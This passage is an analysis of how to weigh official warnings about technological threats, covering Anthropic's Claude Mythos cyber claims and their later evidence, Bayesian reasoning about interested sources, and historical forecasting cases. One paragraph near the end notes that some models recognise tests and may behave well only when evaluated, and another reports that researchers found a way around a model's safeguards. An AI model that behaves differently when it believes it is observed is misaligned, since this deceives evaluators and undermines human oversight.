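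Others recalled that OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019, citing the risk of disinformation, and that society had since adjusted to much stronger systems. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* made this comparison and found "elements of a publicity stunt", but accepted that Anthropic's caution might be justified.

Yoshua Bengio, the chair of the International AI Safety Report, said that Mythos's abilities required urgent international cooperation, Fortune reported. The security consultancy TrustedSec called the model "a meaningful capability jump" and argued against dismissing it just because people were tired of hype.

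Anthropic partly answered the question about false alarms on 22 May, when it published *Project Glasswing* (2026). It reported that reviewers, mostly from six outside firms, had checked 1,752 possible flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated high or critical in severity. The reviewers found 90.6% to be genuine but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. False alarms were therefore fairly rare, but Mythos often overrated the severity of real flaws.

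Stenberg's experience fits this pattern. The Mythos report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and his team accepted one, of low severity. In November, Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* described a second attempt, using an Anthropic scanning service that reported 45 vulnerabilities. The curl team judged five to be minor vulnerabilities and 36 to be ordinary bugs. The scanner had therefore found real defects in 41 of 45 cases, but most were not security problems. Stenberg did not know which model the scanner used, and his team had recently adopted a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

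Curl is also an unusually hard test because other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes, so the easier flaws were gone. Mozilla staff using Mythos found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release, over ten times as many as they had found in an earlier release with Claude Opus 4.6.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the most careful outside review, separates finding a flaw from writing code to exploit it. It put Mythos about seven months ahead of the existing trend in exploit writing, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the trend. The advance in finding flaws was unclear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations in May were 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Older models might have found many of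 the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

Epoch also found that some of the disagreement arose because Anthropic had two versions of Mythos Preview. Some sceptics had correctly described the early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the partners were using a much stronger one.

| What Anthropic suggested in April | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos finds large numbers of real flaws | Reviewers confirmed 1,587 of 1,752 | Right |
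| It judges their severity well | Reviewers confirmed 62% as high or critical | Overstated |
| It is a leap in exploiting flaws | Seven months ahead of trend, by Epoch's estimate | Right |
| It is a leap in finding flaws | More flaws found, but also far more spending | Unproven |

Attackers had made little visible use of these flaws by the summer. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report from the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 126 Glasswing findings with a published identifier and found that attackers had exploited one. He judged the claims about AI "overhyped relative to the evidence available today" and the effect "real but modest". However, Anthropic had kept most of its findings private so that maintainers could fix the flaws before attackers learned of them. Low exploitation is therefore consistent both with the danger being exaggerated and with the scheme working.

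Repairs were slow. By May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down. Garrity (2026) looked again in about September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but its public ledger showed only 202 fixed and 245 withdrawn. Withdrawing a bad report takes less time than fixing a real flaw, so these early totals make bad reports look more common than they are. Anthropic's dashboard, however, listed 421 fixes, more than twice the ledger's figure, and Garrity could not reconcile the two.

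Anthropic disclosed a real finding and gave defenders a head start, but its announcement was also marketing, worded in the way most likely to impress investors. Schneier's flat denial that Mythos was better also went further than the evidence supported. Some critics had commercial interests too, since Aisle makes a competing scanner and VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities.

### How much a motive should count

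A common argument runs, "They benefit from alarm, so discount it." Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large the discount should be:

P(real | warning) = (q × a) / (q × a + (1 − q) × b)

Here q is how likely the threat seemed before the warning, a is the chance that the source would warn if the threat were real, and b is the chance that it would warn if the threat were not real. The figures below are illustrative.

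Suppose that q is 20%. A fairly careful source warns 90% of the time when the threat is real and 30% of the time when it is not. After its warning, the probability is

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24) ≈ 43%

If a strong motive increases b from 30% to 80%, the same warning raises the probability to only about 22%. A source that warns 80% of the time regardless of the facts leaves the probability at 20%.

| Source | Warns if real | Warns if not | After a warning | After silence |
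|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly careful | 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |
| Eager to warn | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| Ignores the facts | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Prefers reassurance | 40% | 5% | 67% | 14% |

Motive matters because it can raise b, the rate of false alarms. Even the worst of these sources, which would warn equally often with or without a threat, leaves the probability of a threat unchanged. A self-interested warning is evidence against a threat only if the source warns more often when there is no threat than when there is one.

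A source's motives alone don't show how likely it is to issue a false warning. A company about to sell shares has a reason to exaggerate, but it also has a reason to avoid claims that outsiders could soon disprove. The best guide is how often the source's past warnings turned out to be wrong, but most official warnings about frontier AI are too recent or too vague to check.

The last row shows why a reluctant source can be persuasive. The same warning about AI carries more weight from a minister who is courting AI investors than from a firm that sells protection.

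A second warning adds to the first only if it rests on separate evidence. Two fairly careful sources that investigated independently would raise the probability from 20% to 69%. If one repeats the other, the probability stays at 43%, where the first warning left it. In April, security minister Dan Jarvis supported his own warning with the thousands of flaws Mythos had found, so a listener who had already heard from Anthropic learned nothing new on that point.

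### Testing an interested source

**Does the statement hurt the speaker's interests?** A developer's claim that its model is too dangerous to release works well as an advertisement. Anthropic's admission in May that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards against misuse of such models was riskier for the company, because a regulator could quote it. AJ Bell reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and said that the fears inside them were "not a marketing stunt". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. These statements are good evidence that the researchers are sincere but weaker evidence of the danger, since people who already fear AI may be more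 likely to take jobs in AI safety.

**Has someone independent repeated the result?** AISI published its own findings on Mythos six days after the announcement. Suppose an outside test comes out positive 80% of the time if a claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A positive result would raise the probability that the claim is true from the 22% left by the eager source to 69%, so one good test can outweigh the doubt created by a source's motive. But independence is often incomplete. Anthropic chose to give AISI access, and Anthropic also supported the development of ExploitBench, one of the tests on which Mythos did best. ExploitBench requires that an exploit actually run, which limits how much that support could have helped.

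A warning is easier to check if it is specific and dated. *Cybersecurity after Mythos* reports that Anthropic consistently said other developers would have models as good as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. It adds that GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos by some measures. On ExploitBench, even an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, seems to have caught up in about four months. Anthropic therefore probably overestimated its lead, an error that made the company look better. Nobody could have noticed the error if Anthropic had said only that rivals would catch up "soon".

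One way to judge a warning is to check whether the speaker acts on it. On 22 May Anthropic said it had not released models of Mythos's class because safeguards were too weak. Eighteen days later it launched Fable 5, a model of that class, to the public. The company had said it would release such models once it had far stronger safeguards, and it may have nearly finished them in May. But outsiders could reasonably ask what had changed in so short a time, especially since Amazon researchers soon found a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. They could also ask why a government that calls AI a grave danger leaves safety tests voluntary.

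**Does the source publish figures that make the danger look smaller?** The NCSC reported a sharp fall in nationally significant incidents in the same review that contained its most alarming forecast. Anthropic does so in part. Its ledger includes withdrawn findings and maintainers' own severity ratings. Garrity used those ratings to work out that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that severely. But Anthropic did not update the ledger for more than three months after launching it in May, and during that time over 150 findings passed the company's own deadline for disclosure.

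## How earlier warnings about new technologies compare

Unlike most warnings about frontier AI, official warnings about older technologies have had time to come true or prove wrong, and governments have declassified much of the evidence behind them.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

After 1945 the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates had to judge when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Its specialists were nuclear physicists and engineers, many from America's wartime project. Soviet security left them with almost no direct information, so they concentrated on the supply of uranium, which they thought they could measure. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), they relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had very little usable ore.

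They also had much better evidence. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. American factories made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in extracting uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium. The analysts decided that a programme of that size was impossible because, according to the geological figures, there wasn't enough ore.

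In October 1946 the office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 it thought one before 1951 was almost impossible. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, from July 1948, gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Analysts repeated those dates on 24 August 1949. Five days later the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, about ten months before the earliest date and nearly four years before the most probable one.

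The analysts had treated one shortage as a firm limit on the whole Soviet programme. They had also based their timetable on America's progress, although Soviet scientists had advantages the Americans had lacked, including captured German experts, stolen secrets and the certainty that a bomb would work. Steury notes that the estimates became more precise but less accurate over three years. The analysts had called the 1946 figures "at best educated guesswork", but this caveat did not help anyone who planned for a Soviet bomb in 1953.

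The NCSC made a similar mistake in 2024 when it assumed that training data would be a bottleneck, which again made the danger look more distant than it was.

### The missile gap

Eight years later, American analysts made the opposite error and overestimated Soviet progress. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another, and in October it launched the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs much faster than the United States, a difference they called the "missile gap".

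*Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, a U.S. Intelligence Community estimate from August 1958, judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The evidence for such large numbers was thin. The estimate counted between four and six long-range test firings and acknowledged that there was no direct evidence of preparations for production or deployment. A footnote explained that the ICBM figures were "selected arbitrarily" to give some measure of Soviet capacity. A reader who skipped the footnote could easily have mistaken them for what the analysts thought the Soviet Union would build.

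The next main estimate, approved in February 1960, did forecast numbers. An internal CIA history reprinted by Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, compares them with what analysts later established:

| Date | Actual launchers | Forecast by most agencies | Forecast by the Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
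| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The middle of the U.S. agencies' estimated range for Soviet missiles in mid-1961 was more than 40 times too high, and the actual number fell below the whole range. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *National Intelligence Estimate*, all the agencies thought more than 200 missiles unlikely, but none of them allowed for fewer than ten. By mid-1961 the United States had well more missiles than the Soviet Union.

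Analysts correctly observed that the Soviet Union had a working ICBM and kept testing it. They inferred that the Soviets would deploy the missile in large numbers. But the missile was so cumbersome that the Soviets built only a few launchers and waited for a better design. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting of mass production.

The military services' interests also appear to have affected their estimates. The Air Force, which would receive much of the money for American missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, while the Army and Navy gave lower ones. Bird and Bird found the worst exaggerations of Soviet strength in whichever service stood to gain. But low estimates suited the Army and Navy, which also had budgets to protect. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence, came closer on ICBMs but did rather badly on medium-range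 missiles, so disinterested analysts could also be wrong.

Better evidence ended the dispute. From August 1960, American satellites photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. In September 1961, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* cut the estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented and estimated about 50.

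The satellites solved a difficult problem, which was to show that something did not exist. By September they and other sources had covered more than half of the areas where ICBM sites were most likely, and had found sites under construction but no confirmed operational site outside the test range. The new sites seemed to have eight launchers each, so the Air Force's earlier forecast of 185 launchers implied about 23 sites. If each had an even chance of lying in the covered areas, the chance of missing all of them was

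0.5²³ ≈ 1 in 8 million

Even 50 launchers, or about six sites, would have escaped notice only 1.6% of the time. The true chances of missing them were higher, because the Soviet Union could have hidden sites or used smaller ones, but the search was still strong evidence.

The September estimate also forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force expected about 250. Most of the analysts worked for the same agencies as before, and they were still predicting nearly two years ahead. The main change was that they could now see construction sites and knew how long a site took to build.

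It is less clear how much the estimates contributed to the panic. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) argued that they had contributed to the crisis without causing it, and blamed the shock of Soviet successes in space and public comparisons between estimated Soviet missiles and planned American ones. The CIA was defending its own record, but the comparisons were unfair because they set what the Soviet Union might build against what the United States had announced.

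### The Rumsfeld Commission's five years

In 1998 the Rumsfeld Commission, created by Congress and led by former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, assessed the missile threat from smaller powers. Its nine members had wide access to secret intelligence. The *Report of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat* (1998) put particular weight on what the intelligence agencies did not know. North Korea had deployed a medium-range missile after a single known test, long before the American government noticed. North Korea and Iran could also buy foreign technology, which would save them years of work.

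The Rumsfeld Commission concluded unanimously that countries newly equipped with ballistic missiles could inflict major destruction on the United States "within about five years of a decision" to acquire the means, or ten years for Iraq. It added that the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years.

Six weeks later, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, which seemed to confirm the warning even though it failed to put a satellite into orbit. But Thielmann pointed out in *Rumsfeld Reprise* that five years after the report, none of the countries had tested a missile with even half the range of an ICBM. North Korea first tested an ICBM successfully in 2017, 19 years after the warning, and Iran still has none. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's assessment (2026), North Korean missiles can now reach the whole United States.

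Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, called the commission "spectacularly wrong" in its main premise. He argued that its members had assumed steady progress from short-range missiles to ICBMs, when even the most advanced industrial countries had suffered serious setbacks. Newcomers still had to master difficult problems such as guidance and bringing a warhead back through the atmosphere. He also argued that the commission had presented unlikely possibilities as prominently as forecasts. His verdict looks a little harsh now that North Korea has ICBMs. The commission was right that North Korea was moving toward them, but its timeline was far too short if it was meant to start in 1998.

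The commissioners' five-year estimate ran from North Korea's decision to build a missile, which outsiders might not detect. The estimate could therefore alarm people immediately but had no clear expiry date. A defender could say in 2003, and again in 2010, that North Korea had not yet decided. If North Korea chose to build its 2017 missile in about 2012, the estimate was correct.

American agencies then made the threats in their own forecasts seem nearer by changing what counted as a threat. Until 1999, they counted a missile as a threat once a country could use it in war. Thielmann noted that the 1999 estimate instead counted it from the first flight test of a missile or space rocket. According to the December 2001 estimate, quoted by PBS, ICBM threats from North Korea and Iran were "most likely" before 2015. That forecast was wrong for Iran, and also for North Korea unless one counts a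 rocket that put a satellite into orbit in 2012.

The forecast for Iran has since moved to 2035, and the condition has become more explicit. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Ballistic Missile Programs* (2025) reports the Defense Intelligence Agency's judgement that Iran could develop a viable ICBM by then if it decided to. In February 2026 President Trump left out both the condition and the date when, making a case for possible strikes on Iran, he told Congress that the country was working on missiles that would "soon" reach the United States. Landay, Pamuk and Slattery (2026) reported that sources familiar with the intelligence knew of no change to the 2035 judgement.

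### Iraq's weapons

In September 2002, as Congress debated whether to authorise war, senators asked for an intelligence estimate of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The agencies had not produced a thorough joint assessment since December 2000, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's later inquiry. They finished the new estimate within weeks.

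The intelligence agencies' evidence about Iraq's weapons was mostly old or indirect. UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998. For their claims about mobile biological laboratories, the agencies relied heavily on one defector, code-named Curveball. American analysts had not questioned him themselves, and he later admitted lying. The analysts also knew that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

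The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and said it would "probably" have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it. The analysts admitted that they lacked specific information on many important points, and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme.

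After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of biological weapons, no substantial stockpiles of chemical ones and no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, found that almost the only correct judgement was that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed.

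In the cover letter to its 2005 report, the WMD Commission called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" about Iraq's weapons and gave three main causes. The agencies had collected little good information, analysed it badly and failed to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions. Analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding part of its programme through "vigorous denial and deception", so finding little evidence did not make them doubt that the weapons existed. An analyst who reasons this way can't learn from a failed search, whereas the missile analysts eventually did in 1961.

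A week before the vote, the CIA published an unclassified paper that stated its conclusions more confidently than the secret estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found "striking differences" between the two and regarded them as misrepresentation by the agencies themselves. The Senate inquiry reached a similar conclusion about the paper's missing caveats.

Embarrassment over an earlier mistake may also have led the agencies to overestimate the threat from Iraq. In 1991 inspectors had found that Iraq was much closer to a nuclear weapon than the agencies had believed, and the agencies did not want to underestimate it again. Forecasters who underestimated AI progress in mathematics could overcorrect in the same way.

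### A terrorist attack by the end of 2013

In December 2008 a bipartisan commission led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent published *World at Risk*. The commission had interviewed more than 250 experts and officials. It knew that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, that someone had killed five Americans with anthrax sent by mail in 2001, and that al-Qaeda had sought deadlier weapons. None of this evidence provided a yearly rate of attacks from which to calculate a probability.

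The commissioners wrote that unless the world acted decisively and urgently, it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. They thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. They gave an event, a probability and an end date, which is unusually specific for a public warning.

Terrorists carried out no nuclear or mass-casualty biological attack by that date. In April 2013 someone mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator, but the letters killed nobody. They could count as a biological attack under a broad definition, though few readers in 2008 would have had such an attack in mind.

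One failed forecast at just over 50% is weak evidence against the forecasters, since such events should fail to happen almost half the time. Defenders could also point to the word "unless" in the forecast and argue that governments had acted. That argument is difficult to make because in January 2010 the commission itself gave the American government an F for its preparations to respond quickly to a biological attack. If the world had not taken the recommended action, the forecast's condition was met and it should count as a failed forecast.

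The most likely explanation is that the commissioners underestimated how hard such weapons are to make and use, and overestimated how many capable people wanted to do so. Today's concern about AI and biology rests on similar reasoning. A model that supplies missing knowledge removes one obstacle and so makes an attack more likely, but forecasting an attack also requires evidence about the people who would attempt it.

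### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

In 1991, Winn Schwartau, a security writer, warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", comparing a future cyberattack to Japan's surprise attack of 1941. The best-known version of the comparison came in October 2012, when Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, described a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life, with derailed trains, poisoned water and widespread power cuts.

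Panetta had real incidents to cite. Malware had recently disabled more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and intruders had got into the control systems of some American utilities. He gave no date or probability. He was also pressing Congress to revive a cyber security bill that had stalled that summer.

No single attack has matched his description, but serious attacks have happened. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to roughly 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. The U.S. Intelligence Community now judges that several states and criminal groups can disrupt American infrastructure or gain access to its networks in advance. It also reports that in March 2026 a group linked to Iran claimed to have erased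 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company.

Panetta was right that attackers could do physical and economic damage at a distance, but his Pearl Harbor metaphor misled people about the form that damage would take. Pearl Harbor was one morning's attack by one enemy, whereas most damage from cyberattacks has come from many separate crimes and intrusions, often through fixable flaws. A government that prepares for one spectacular attack may neglect hospitals that lose a week's work to ransomware. States may also have refrained from a large attack because they feared retaliation, and counting their capabilities would not reveal that fear.

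A warning phrased as a metaphor can't be scored as right or wrong, because people can disagree about whether an event fits it. They disagree about whether NotPetya was a "cyber Pearl Harbor," and warnings of AI's "Chernobyl" or "tipping point" have the same problem.

### Quantum computers and Mosca's inequality

A quantum computer uses the physics of very small systems to do some calculations far faster than an ordinary computer. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough one could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. His mathematical proof is much firmer evidence of danger than anything the analysts had on Iraq. The uncertainty is about when someone will build such a machine.

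According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, no country has yet built a quantum computer that can break widely used encryption, and it is unclear when one will. Estimates of the number of quantum bits, or qubits, needed have fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking a common form of RSA encryption would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney estimated that it could be done with fewer than a million qubits in less than a week. The estimate fell because researchers had found better methods, so an analyst who only counted qubits would have missed much of the progress, much as the CIA's analysts missed the Soviet bomb by counting uranium.

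In a 2024 survey of specialists by Michele Mosca and Marco Piani, the average probability of a code-breaking machine within ten years was between 19% and 34%, depending on how one interprets the answers.

Waiting for the machine would be a mistake, because an attacker can store encrypted messages now and read them later. Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, expressed the problem as an inequality. Data are at risk if

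x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to change to safe encryption, and z is the number of years until the machine exists. A message sent just before the change is complete, in year y, has to stay secret until year x + y. If the machine arrives sooner, someone who stored the message can read it while it still matters.

Suppose an organisation needs 8 years to change its systems and the machine is 12 years away:

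| Data | x | x + y | Result when z is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card details | 3 | 11 | Safe, with a year to spare |
| Commercial plans | 10 | 18 | At risk if sent from year 2 onwards |
| Diplomatic cables | 20 | 28 | At risk now, including those sent in the past 8 years |

The diplomats are already too late to protect some messages, even though the machine is 12 years away. The inequality can therefore guide a decision even when the date is very uncertain, and it also works with probabilities. If x + y is ten years, the survey implies a 19–34% chance that the data are at risk, which is enough to justify a measure that is worthwhile when the risk is above 10%.

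Governments have mostly set deadlines for replacing public-key cryptography that quantum computers could break, without specifying when they expect such computers to exist. In 2024 America's standards institute, NIST, proposed discouraging the vulnerable methods at commonly used security strengths after 2030 and forbidding them at any strength after 2035. In 2025 EU governments agreed to protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030 and as many others as feasible by 2035. Britain's NCSC also wants the change finished by 2035, with the most important systems done by about 2030. The NSA will require new equipment in American national security systems to comply from January 2027.

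These deadlines all depend on an assumed value of z, which may be based on the wrong threat. The inequality holds whatever breaks the encryption. The weaknesses in current cryptography that American officials disclosed in December 2026 came from AI companies' research, not from a quantum computer. If AI can find a practical attack on a widely used method, z could be shorter than surveys of quantum physicists suggest, and organisations would benefit from making their encryption easy to replace more than once.

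### The cases side by side

| Warning | Timescale stated | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 | Tested in August 1949 | Analysts treated a uranium shortage as a firm limit |
| Missile gap, February 1960 | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 | 4 | They inferred deployment from ability |
| Soviet missiles, September 1961 | 75–125 launchers by mid-1963 | 91 | Satellites showed the construction sites |
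| Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | About five years from a decision | North Korea in 2017, Iran not yet | Hidden starting point, and setbacks ignored |
| Iraq, 2002 | Some weapons already, nuclear by 2010 | None of the stockpiles existed | Assumptions took the place of evidence |
| Terrorist attack, 2008 | By the end of 2013 | No mass-casualty attack | Too little weight on practical obstacles and intent |
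| "Cyber Pearl Harbor", 2012 | None | Many serious attacks, none like the description | A metaphor in place of a forecast |
| Quantum computers | Unclear, with defences due by 2035 | Not yet | Too early to judge |

American analysts expected the Soviet atomic bomb later than it came and Soviet missiles sooner than they did, and Soviet secrecy caused both errors. Assuming that officials always exaggerate threats would have made the first error worse.

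When officials overestimated a danger, they were usually right that the technology was possible. Soviet ICBMs worked, North Korea built ICBMs of its own, and hackers did cut off electricity. The officials were wrong about how many weapons would be built, how soon the threat would arrive, or whether anyone would choose to attack.

### What carries over to AI

Officials assessing AI have an advantage over the missile analysts because they can test the technology directly. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and measure how well it writes exploits, whereas the CIA had to infer the Soviet missile's qualities from radar and radio signals. Disputes about what released models can do should therefore be settled faster than the dispute over the missile gap was, and several already have been.

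Unreleased models are more like hidden missiles. A foreign laboratory's best system may be months ahead of anything it has published, so officials who warn about it have to rely on intelligence or guesswork, as do officials who want to know what attackers are doing. Testing shows that a model can carry out an attack, just as the Soviet tests of 1957 showed that the missile could fly. The mistaken belief in a missile gap came from treating those tests as evidence of how many missiles the Soviets would have.

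However, going from having a capability to using it is a shorter step for software than for missiles. American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would need up to 500,000 construction workers to build a large ICBM force. A gang that wants to run a thousand copies of an open-weight model needs computers, which it can rent. Soviet leaders decided not to deploy their first ICBM in large numbers because it was cumbersome, and AI models have no equivalent obstacle. The false alarm over the missile gap is therefore only limited reassurance about AI.

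The Soviet bomb suggests that followers can move faster than pioneers. Soviet scientists already knew that a bomb was possible, so they did not have to spend effort finding out. When Anthropic announced what Mythos could do in April 2026, every other developer learned that such a model was possible, and a company that copies a known result can skip many failed experiments. This is a reason to expect other developers to catch up quickly even when the original developer keeps its methods secret.

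AI evidence also goes out of date much faster. A Soviet missile site took about two years to build, so a photograph from 1961 was still useful for a forecast about 1963. The Japanese institute found that advanced exploit-writing had spread only a little to open-weight models, but that finding was out of date before it was published. Because AI capabilities on some tasks double every few months, an official who relies on last year's tests may underestimate the threat, as happened in 1949, rather than overestimate it, as happened in 1961.

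The source of the evidence is different too. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to frighten opponents, and nobody could inspect it. AI companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate, but customers and institutes can check many of their claims. The companies also build the technology in the countries issuing the warnings, so a government can require them to hand over evidence, which the United States could never do with the Soviet Union.

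The Iraq case is a warning for people who test AI for dangerous intentions. Some models recognise tests, so evaluators have reason to be cautious about good behaviour, just as Iraq's record of concealment was a reason for caution in 2002. But if an evaluator counts bad behaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof of concealment, no result can count as evidence of safety. Evaluators can avoid this by deciding beforehand which results would be reassuring, such as good behaviour in a test that the model shows no sign of recognising.

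### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning may fail to come true because people acted on it. The year 2000 computer bug is the standard example. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers could demonstrate the fault by setting a computer's clock forward, and they knew exactly when it would matter. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs.

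Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some systems did fail, including a computer at a Sheffield hospital that miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Many people concluded that the warnings about the millennium bug had been a false alarm, but engineers replied that little went wrong because the repairs had worked.

A quiet New Year does little to settle this. Suppose that beforehand someone gave a 50% chance that the danger was serious, and that repairs would prevent visible disaster 90% of the time if it was. If the danger was not serious, a quiet night was certain. After a quiet night the chance that the danger had been serious is

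(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

so the observer has learned almost nothing. Places that made few repairs are much more informative. If a serious danger would have left them unharmed only 20% of the time, finding them unharmed lowers the chance from 50% to about 17%.

The economist John Quiggin used this kind of comparison in 2005 to argue that much of the spending was unnecessary, since countries and small businesses that had prepared little also had few problems. The argument is good, but they often depended less on old computers, and they benefited when international suppliers corrected shared software. The most reasonable conclusion is that repairing critical systems was necessary but checking everything else in advance often was not, because many minor faults would have been cheaper to fix after they appeared.

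The NCSC may face the same argument over its forecast of a ransomware attack on infrastructure with AI-powered malware by 2028, which it published to encourage better defences. If no such attack happens, some people will credit the defences and others will say the NCSC exaggerated.

Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving two probabilities. An agency might say, with invented figures, that the chance of such an attack is 85% if companies install fixes as slowly as they do now and 60% if most do so within 14 days. It could later check which condition held. It could also compare companies that followed the advice with similar companies that didn't, though careful companies are likely to differ in other ways. Counting attempted attacks would also help, because better defences reduce successful attacks more than attempted ones.

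Warnings can also help bring about what they predict. In 1967 Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, said that the United States would not have built such a large nuclear arsenal if it had known Soviet plans more accurately, and that each side's build-up had driven the other's. Officials who warn that a rival is about to win an AI race could persuade their own developers to take fewer precautions.

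### How accurate technology forecasts usually are

Studies that score large sets of forecasts are a better guide to how often forecasts fail than famous cases are. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) examined forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Expert assessors rated the forecasts' overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about technologies with physical effects, such as new weapons and vehicles.

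In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright (2002) had a panel judge the list, and it found that fewer than half had appeared in time, compared with about 80% of those in computing and communications. Albright attributed the higher rate in those fields to long, steady improvements in the underlying components, which made innovations easier to predict.

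Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013) found that forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and that short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

AI belongs with computing, where trends have been steady and forecasters have done best. This supports extrapolating measured capabilities a year or two ahead more than confidently rejecting such forecasts. However, these studies mostly scored forecasts of whether a technology would exist. They give much less support to forecasts that terrorists or criminals will use it, which is where the warnings of 2008 and 2012 went wrong. Biological attacks also require physical skills, and forecasters have done worst at predicting physical technologies.

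The cases in the table can't show how often warnings fail, because historians and journalists choose interesting cases. Suppose that agencies issue 100 warnings, that 80 turn out to be right, and that writers discuss 15 of the 20 failures but only 5 of the successes. A reader who knows only the published cases will see 15 failures in 20 and think agencies are wrong 75% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

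People remember some intelligence successes as failures and forget others. Ryan and Keeley show in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that the US government had expected the launch of the first satellite in 1957, and that the press created the often repeated story of a missed warning. The office that misjudged Stalin's bomb also judged correctly, despite many alarming reports, that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West in the late 1940s. Steury cites a CIA historian who considered this the office's most important contribution, but few people remember it because no attack came.
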